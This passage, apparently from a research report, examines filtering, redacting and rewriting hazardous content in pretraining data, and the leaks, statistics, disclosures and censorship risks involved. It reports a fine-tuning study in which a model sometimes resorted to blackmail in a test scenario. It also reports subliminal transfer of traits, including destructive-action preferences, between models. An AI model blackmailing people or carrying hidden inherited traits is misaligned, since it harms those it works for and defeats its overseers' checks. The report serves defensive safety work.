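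Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for a random sample of these surviving passages and found near-copies of every one. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, only about 1% survived, and a larger share of those were simple patterns such as consecutive Roman numerals. But the 40% figure is probably too high for technical text. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with another model, many of the memorised passages were software licences, which appear online in many versions.

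A model also combines what it learns from slightly different copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted ten copies of a 100-token passage into a book and fine-tuned a model on the book. They measured memorisation by how well the model's predictions distinguished inserted passages from new ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.59 for a single copy, 0.90 for ten identical copies, and 0.87 when they changed four tokens in each extra copy. Almost 30% of the duplicated passages in the Pile, a widely used training corpus, had a near-copy with at most four tokens changed.

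Redaction could be less effective if a classifier redacts different words in each copy of a text, because a model may learn the original from the copies together. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 versions of one text, with about half the tokens in each version replaced at random. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce the original. Few hazardous passages will have that many copies, but a developer should still redact the same passage everywhere it appears, rather than let the classifier judge each copy separately.

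Translations are harder to find. They may contain few or none of the terms on a keyword list like the one O'Brien and colleagues used, so they may never reach the classifier. A surviving Persian copy might not teach a small model much that it can use in English, since Oji and colleagues found that facts transferred poorly in the other direction, from English to Persian. But a user who asks in Persian wouldn't need the fact to transfer.

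### Why a low score on a rewrite proves little

A hazard classifier learns from ordinary documents, so it may rely on the words that usually appear in hazardous ones. A rewriter can change those words without changing what a reader can learn from the text. For example, it could turn the sentence about Harwick's doctors into "For the fever that comes off the wetlands, they give as much corvaline as two paper clips weigh." A paper clip weighs about a gram, so the sentence still gives the dose. But it no longer contains the phrase "marsh fever", so if the first stage of the filter requires two listed terms, the page will never reach the classifier.

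The problem gets worse if the developer also uses the classifier to choose between rewrites. Suppose a rewriter produces 18 versions of a document, as in the detoxification method described earlier, and all 18 contain the dose. If the classifier misses each one with a 10% chance, independently of the others, the chance that at least one version gets a low score is

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

A developer who keeps the lowest-scoring version would therefore leave the dose in 85% of such documents, compared with 10% if the rewriter produced only one version. In practice, the classifier's errors on versions of the same document would be correlated, so the increase would be smaller. Training a rewriter to get low scores would create the same problem, because it rewards any wording that the classifier misses.

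### Traits that come from the rewriter

Text written by a language model can also pass on some of that model's traits to a model trained on it, even when the text has nothing to do with those traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it **subliminal learning**. In their basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and the student sometimes came to prefer cats too.

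Cloud and colleagues found that this mostly required the teacher and the student to have the same starting weights. Later results broadly support the finding that sharing them makes the effect much stronger. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with a million number sequences written by a Qwen model. Students built on the same Qwen model named cats as their favourite in 57% to 80% of answers, compared with only a few percent for a Llama student.

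Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared many small models that differed in only one or two respects. They counted how often a student's preference for an animal exceeded that of every comparison student trained on neutral numbers. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, and in 19% when they had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order. Among those runs, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 points when teacher and student were the same model and 0.8 points when they differed.

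Using a different starting model may not always prevent transfer. In all eight comparisons in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), students built on a different model picked up the trait at least as strongly. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites work in which traits transferred between model families and survived paraphrasing of the whole dataset.

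Most of this research is about preferences, but skills can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to general instructions. A student built on the same model and trained on those answers became 16.8 points more accurate at counting letters, while a student built on a different model didn't improve. Counting letters is a general skill, however, and none of these experiments shows a specific fact, such as a dose, passing through unrelated text.

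For pretraining, the risk is probably small, because the new model starts from random weights and the rewriter is usually a different model. The risk would be greater if a developer continued training a model on rewrites by a fine-tuned version of that same model. Using a rewriter from another model family is an easy precaution.

### Changing who wrote the answers

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, posted in June 2026, reports a related problem with filters in fine-tuning. The team took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet had its usual fine-tuning and trained it on 10,000 prompts, with answers written either by a larger Gemini model or by unrelated models. The model trained on Gemini answers often doubted that the year was really 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, while training on the other answers largely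 produced neither behavior.

The team then dropped the 734 prompts that had at least one answer mentioning a date, but this had almost no effect on the confusion about dates. Keeping the prompts and replacing the Gemini answers with the other models' answers removed the confusion. The team got the same results for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. They suggest that when they drop the clearest examples, related behaviour in the remaining answers produces the same effect.

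This experiment concerns how fine-tuning changes behaviour, so it gives no reason to doubt that dropping technical documents from pretraining data reduces what a model knows. It does support replacing bad examples with good ones when the aim is to change how a model behaves, as *Safety Pretraining* did with its rewrites.

### Checking the treated text

A developer can look for surviving hazardous knowledge before training. For rewrites, a useful first step is to use a judge that played no part in producing or choosing them, preferably a model from another developer that is given the original and the rewrite side by side. Judges differ in what they flag. In an example from *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), the pretraining filters didn't flag an advertisement for cannabis sweets, but two safety models classified it as unsafe and a third as controversial.

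The judge needs testing too. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a language model checked text from a teacher that preferred destructive actions, such as deleting files. It caught all five destructive examples prepared as a test, but a judge that catches only 55% of such cases would still do so about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). A developer should plant at least a hundred known leaks among the rewrites. In the same experiment, the judge removed just one of 1,200 examples, and students trained on the rest were no less destructive. A judge that can find hazardous content by reading text may still miss a trait that the text passes on.

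A more direct check is to write questions that a reader can answer only with the hazardous detail, such as "How many grams of corvaline do the doctors give?" The reader can be a capable language model that answers with no text, with the original, and with the rewrite. If its accuracy in these three cases is $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$, the share of the detail that survives is roughly

$$\frac{a_2 - a_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

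For example, if the reader scores 27% with no text, 95% with the original and 34% with the rewrite, the rewrite keeps about 10% of the original's improvement in the score. The wrong options should be plausible doses. When Oji and colleagues used random wrong answers instead of plausible ones, their most heavily filtered model's score rose from 32.4% to 42.4%.

This test can miss knowledge that is scattered across documents. Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 could identify the cities after fine-tuning on the distance examples, but essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of them in its prompt and wasn't allowed to reason in writing. A developer could let the reader reason and give it several related documents at once. Training a small model on the treated text and questioning it is more reliable, though a larger model might still infer more.

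A developer can find untreated copies by searching the rest of the corpus for passages that resemble the flagged ones. Many deduplication programs look for exact matches of at least 50 tokens, but Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye showed that four well-spaced changes in a 100-token passage are enough to prevent a match. Searching for five-token matches finds far more copies but also a lot of harmless text, so it makes sense to search only for the hazardous passage and run a judge on the matches. Finding translations requires searching by meaning, using a model that represents several languages in the same way.

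Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an answer, could in principle trace surviving knowledge to its source, but they don't yet do this well for facts. In the Wikipedia experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, at most 26% of the ten sentences ranked most influential named both entities in the fact.

### How much a clean sample proves

As the section on rewriting mentioned, up to 1% of rewrites could still leak even if a random check of 300 finds nothing. If the true share is $p$, the chance of a clean sample is $(1-p)^{300}$, and the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

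$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

The bound falls only in proportion to the number of rewrites checked:

| Rewrites checked, with no leaks found | Upper bound on the share that leak | Leaks possible in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These figures hold only if the check detects every leak. If it detects 80% of them, the bound for 300 rewrites rises to about 1.25%, or 12,500 leaks.

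How much 10,000 leaks matter depends on what they contain. The model will probably learn the dose of corvaline if they all reveal it, but if each reveals a different minor detail, most of those details may appear too rarely for the model to learn. A developer can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling the riskiest documents separately. If 20,000 of the rewrites come from the documents with the highest hazard scores, finding no leaks in a sample of 300 from that group puts an upper bound of about 200 on the group's leaks.

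If the developer finds one leak in the 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, or 16,000 leaks. Correcting that rewrite barely changes the bound, because the other leaks are still in the corpus. The developer has to fix whatever caused the leak, rewrite the documents again and check a new random sample.

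## Which treatment suits which flagged document?

A developer rarely knows for certain whether a flagged document is hazardous, so choosing a treatment means weighing a possible harm against a fairly certain loss of useful text. The rule below was derived for this report, and its numbers are invented.

### When does a weight between 0 and 1 make sense?

Let $p$ be the probability that a document is hazardous, $L$ the harm if a model learns the hazardous content, and $V$ the value of keeping the document, in the same units. Suppose that harm and value are both proportional to the document's weight $w$. The expected benefit is then

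$$U(w) = wV - w\,pL = w\,(V - pL)$$

The term in brackets is the same at every weight. If it is positive, more weight is always better, so the best weight is 1, and if it is negative, the best weight is 0. The developer should therefore drop the document when $p$ is above $V/L$ and otherwise keep it whole. If the harm is 50 times the value, the cut-off for $p$ is 2%.

A classifier's score is not the same thing as $p$, which the developer has to estimate from a hand-checked sample of each score band. In the earlier example of a million documents, the three thresholds produce these bands:

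| Score band | Documents | Hazardous | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the high threshold | 750 | 600 | 80% |
| Between the middle and high thresholds | 1,250 | 300 | 24% |
| Between the low and middle thresholds | 7,800 | 80 | 1% |

With a cut-off of 2%, the developer drops the top two bands and keeps the third. If the harm is 200 times the value, the cut-off falls to 0.5% and the developer drops all three bands. Neither cut-off gives any band a weight of 0.5, so a developer would need another reason to downweight.

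Downweighting may be better than keeping or dropping a document because repeated text loses value. If a document's value grows only with the square root of its weight $w$, while its expected harm grows in proportion to $w$, the net benefit is $V\sqrt{w} - w\,pL$. When $pL = V$, keeping and dropping both give zero, but a weight of 0.25 gives $V/4$. If a few exposures are enough to teach the hazardous fact, so that harm also grows with the square root of the weight, the best weight is again 0 or 1.

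Another reason to downweight is that a model doesn't learn a fact that appears below some threshold frequency. Suppose the harm is zero until the weight reaches some level $\tau$, then jumps to $L$. A weight just below $\tau$ is always better than dropping the document, since it keeps some value and does no harm. But the developer has to know $\tau$ to choose that weight. If $\tau$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that a weight of $w$ reaches it is $w$. The expected harm is then $w\,pL$, so the all-or-nothing rule applies again.

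Harmless facts also have to stay above the threshold. Suppose a model learns facts that appear at least 100 times per billion documents. A hazardous fact appears 200 times, always in flagged documents, and a harmless one appears 80 times in unflagged documents and 100 times in flagged ones. If flagged documents are given a weight of at least 0.2 but below 0.5, the model learns the harmless fact and not the hazardous one. If the harmless fact appeared 100 times in unflagged documents, dropping the flagged ones would work just as well. For a model ten times as large, the threshold falls to about 7, so the model would learn the harmless fact even if the flagged documents were dropped. Downweighting therefore helps only within a fairly narrow range, which a developer would have trouble finding in advance.

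The rule also treats each document separately. If 40 other pages give the dose of corvaline, dropping one page achieves almost nothing. It makes more sense to choose one treatment for all the pages that contain the same fact.

### A manual, a textbook chapter and a news report

Redaction and rewriting can do better than a lower weight because they can remove more of the hazard than of the value. If a treatment leaves a share $v$ of the value and a share $h$ of the hazard, its expected benefit is

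$$vV - h\,pL$$

Downweighting has $v = h$, which is why it gains nothing in the simple case.

Take three documents. One is a manual on dosing corvaline, with nothing else in it. Another is a long textbook chapter on fevers, one paragraph of which gives the dose. The last is a news report about people in Harwick who fell ill after taking the drug, with bits of the dosing scattered through the quotations. Assume that a company running a model on its own servers can stop nine misuses in ten, so that the harm is ten times higher with open weights:

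| Document | $V$ | $L$, closed weights | $L$, open weights | Redaction leaves | Rewriting leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | 20 | 200 | 10% of value, 10% of hazard | 10% of value, 10% of hazard |
| Chapter | 20 | 20 | 200 | 95% of value, 10% of hazard | 85% of value, 10% of hazard |
| News report | 5 | 2 | 20 | 60% of value, 30% of hazard | 90% of value, 10% of hazard |

The best treatment for each, with its expected benefit, is then:

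| Document | Closed, $p$ = 80% | Closed, $p$ = 1% | Open, $p$ = 80% | Open, $p$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Drop (0) | Keep (0.8) | Drop (0) | Drop (0) |
| Chapter | Redact (17.4) | Keep (19.8) | Redact (3.0) | Redact (18.8) |
| News report | Rewrite (4.3) | Keep (5.0) | Rewrite (2.9) | Keep (4.8) |

The **manual** has no content worth separating from the hazard, so redacting or rewriting it has much the same effect as downweighting it and is never the best treatment. If the model will have open weights, even a 1% chance that the manual is hazardous is enough reason to drop it.

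Redacting the **textbook chapter** keeps a lot of ordinary medicine. But when the weights are open and the classifier is confident, redaction is only slightly better than dropping the whole chapter. Dropping would be better if redaction left more than about 12% of the hazard instead of 10%. That could easily happen if the exercises at the end of the chapter use the dose. The developer should then redact those too or rewrite the chapter.

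The **news report** is a typical false positive, since it discusses a hazard without teaching much about it. Keeping it is best when the classifier is unsure. When the classifier is confident, rewriting is best because redaction would leave gaps in half the quotations. With closed weights, however, rewriting is better than keeping only if it preserves at least 71% of the document's value. It might preserve less if the rewriter invents details about a real event, and the table also doesn't account for the work of checking the rewrite.

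A developer can't sort millions of documents by hand, but the share of flagged tokens in each document is a reasonable guide to its treatment, as with Dolma's rule for personal data.

### What open weights change

A company can correct a hosted model after release. Casper and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have recalled its open-weights model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint framework from the organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that developers should set more cautious limits for open models, because the same capability is more likely to lead to misuse that nobody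 can stop.

This raises $L$, but open weights also reduce how much harm a treatment prevents, because someone who can fine-tune the model can restore the missing knowledge. If such people account for half of the expected harm, dropping a document prevents only the other half, and the developer should halve $L$ in the rule. Their share may be smaller for the largest models, which, as Tse and colleagues point out, take substantial compute and expertise to run and fine-tune.

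Openness also makes tagging and recontextualisation a poor choice for technical hazards, since both leave the facts in the model.

### What developers disclose

Developers of recent open models say that they filter, but they publish very little about how much.

Reflection AI released its first open-weights model, Beam, in November 2026, after pretraining it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The filters described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* cover personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, but not yet individual harms. The report's safety section gives no figures for how much was filtered, although Reflection does report that safety examples made up 1.6% of one fine-tuning dataset. Beam's protection against harmful requests therefore seems to rest mainly on post-training, which a user with the weights can undo. After post-training, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful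 requests in the company's tests.

OpenAI filtered the training text for its gpt-oss models with the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content filters from GPT-4o, according to the model card, *gpt oss*. The card gives the size of the training text as trillions of tokens but doesn't include how many the filters removed. For the closed model GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentions only "rigorous filtering" to maintain quality and reduce risks.

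In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and the company concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk. The test is useful for deciding whether to release the model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining filter. Casper and colleagues count it as evidence that this filter was ineffective. They add that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered and how much compute the filtering took, so it is hard to tell why some filters succeed and others fail.

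The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement-learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but it still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

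A fall of 9.5 points leaves most of the ability in place. One reason may be that the filtering started late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Unless Moonshot had also filtered K3's pretraining text, the model had probably learned a lot about hacking before the filtering began. Another reason may be the subject, since a model that can find a flaw in order to fix it already has most of the ability needed to exploit it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and they leave open whether it can separate abilities as closely related as attacking software and defending it.

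### Filter the text or check the users?

The argument for filtering at the source is that a model can't give anyone information it never learned. But filtering also withholds that information from legitimate users, such as a doctor who needs to know the dose of corvaline.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, prefers to leave the knowledge in the model and check who is asking for it. Many questions are harmless from one person and dangerous from another, and a model can't distinguish the two from the conversation alone because users can lie about who they are. An attacker can also split a harmful request into ordinary-looking questions. Wybitul proposes that experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories, each with its own check. Basic knowledge would be open to everyone, more sensitive material would require proof of identity, and the riskiest material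 would require a professional certificate. The system would refuse sensitive requests unless the user had passed the right check.

Wybitul estimates that identity checks would cost less than $2 per user. Even a crude version that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect about 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he cites an existing safety filter that wrongly refuses about 0.5%. He reasonably argues that the inconvenience would be small overall, though it would fall almost entirely on biologists. He also acknowledges that the system would link people's names to their questions, and that researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access.

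OpenAI already restricts some abilities by customer. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that only a limited group of testers would get the full hacking ability of a model the company was about to release broadly. Two months later, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber for a small number of approved customers, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*.

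The two sides are partly talking about different products. With a hosted model, access controls can preserve useful knowledge that filtering would remove. These controls don't help with open weights, because nobody can check the identity of a person running a model on their own computer, so the developer can only choose what goes into the weights.

A developer could combine the approaches by offering a filtered model to everyone and a full one to verified users. Wybitul considers separate models robust, because the restricted knowledge is physically absent from the public one, but impractical, because a company might need dozens of versions. A single pair could cost much less. The developer could pretrain the filtered model, then continue training a copy on the withheld documents, which would save a second pretraining run. In the experiments described earlier, filtered protein models recovered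 with little training, though this also makes filtering weaker against attackers who can train the model. Language models might take more training to catch up, and the company would have to guard the full model's weights carefully.

### The same tools in a censor's hands

A method that filters out text about biological weapons can filter out text about a massacre just as well. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that methods for making models safe are also tools for censorship and manipulation, and that governments and companies already use them this way. They count filtering pretraining data among these tools. Filtering takes far more money and expertise than changing a model's instructions, but it has a deeper effect, because a model can't normally produce information that was absent from its training.

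Ball and Hackemann's evidence comes mainly from China. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and building a database of forbidden keywords. Censorship can also affect models whose developers don't want to censor anything. In research they cite, Western models avoided some topics when asked in Simplified Chinese, apparently because censorship had already shaped the available text.

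This doesn't show that research on hazardous documents has made censorship worse, because a government that controls its country's AI companies could already use keyword lists to delete documents. But the newer methods would let a censor be more precise. A keyword list removes whole pages about a protest, which leaves obvious gaps, whereas token-level redaction or rewriting could remove one fact from each page and leave the rest. Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, but they ask researchers to consider how others might misuse their methods. They also recommend competition between models, better auditing and public education.

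They also distinguish censorship, which makes information unavailable, from manipulation, which changes what people believe, often without their noticing. Dropping a document can only censor, but rewriting it can also manipulate if the new version replaces a fact instead of leaving it out.

Users are probably less likely to notice silent rewriting than deletion, though this is based on reasoning, not experiment. If a developer deletes every account of the fever outbreak in Harwick, a good model may admit that it has no information, and a user can look elsewhere. If the developer rewrites every account to say that nobody fell ill, the model will answer confidently and the user will have no reason to check. The difference is smaller for models that guess when they lack knowledge, such as the one that called bone cysts bacteria.

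An investigator who already suspects tampering may find rewriting easier to prove than dropping. A gap could be an accident, because no corpus contains everything. When the investigator rephrases a question, a model that is guessing to fill a gap should also vary its answers, while a model trained on a planted falsehood should repeat it in much the same form. If the developer publishes the corpus, anyone can compare a rewritten page with the original. A developer who wants outsiders' trust should therefore rule out false replacements and label rewritten documents as rewritten.

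### Records of treated documents

Good records would answer much of the censorship objection, and a developer needs them anyway. A useful log has an entry for every treated document:

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Source, date and a fingerprint of the original text | Finding the original and its copies |
| Hazard category, and the written definition in force | Checking that the filter stayed within its purpose |
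| Classifier version, score and threshold | Reversing mistakes when a better classifier is available |
| Treatment, with the weight or the positions of redacted tokens | Reproducing exactly what the model saw |
| For rewrites: the model, prompt and resulting text | Tracing errors and repeating a failed batch |
| Results of any later check | Estimating how many hazards remain |

A log of 10 million documents, at about a kilobyte per entry, takes up 10 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the corpus's size. The log only has to point to the rewritten texts because they are already in the training data.

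The flagged originals are more sensitive because they are useful to an attacker. The developer should store them separately under strict access controls and keep the log private too, since a list of sources is almost as useful as the documents. Deleting the originals would be safer, but wrongly flagged documents would then be harder to restore, and the developer could not train the paired models described above.

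Developers could still publish the total number of documents and tokens that received each treatment, by hazard category, along with the thresholds, the estimated error rates on real web text and the compute used. O'Brien and colleagues published similar figures for their biology filters. These figures would let other developers compare filters, which they can't do from the current model cards.

Totals can't rule out censorship, so an independent auditor would need to see the log. When it releases the model, the developer could publish a fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone edits an entry, so that the auditor can later confirm the log is the original. Reading a random sample wouldn't be enough, because by the earlier calculation, a sample of 300 with no political documents could still leave 100,000 of them among 10 million, and those could easily include every account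 of a historical event. The auditor should also search the log and the originals for particular events, people and parties, and ask for the reason behind each match.
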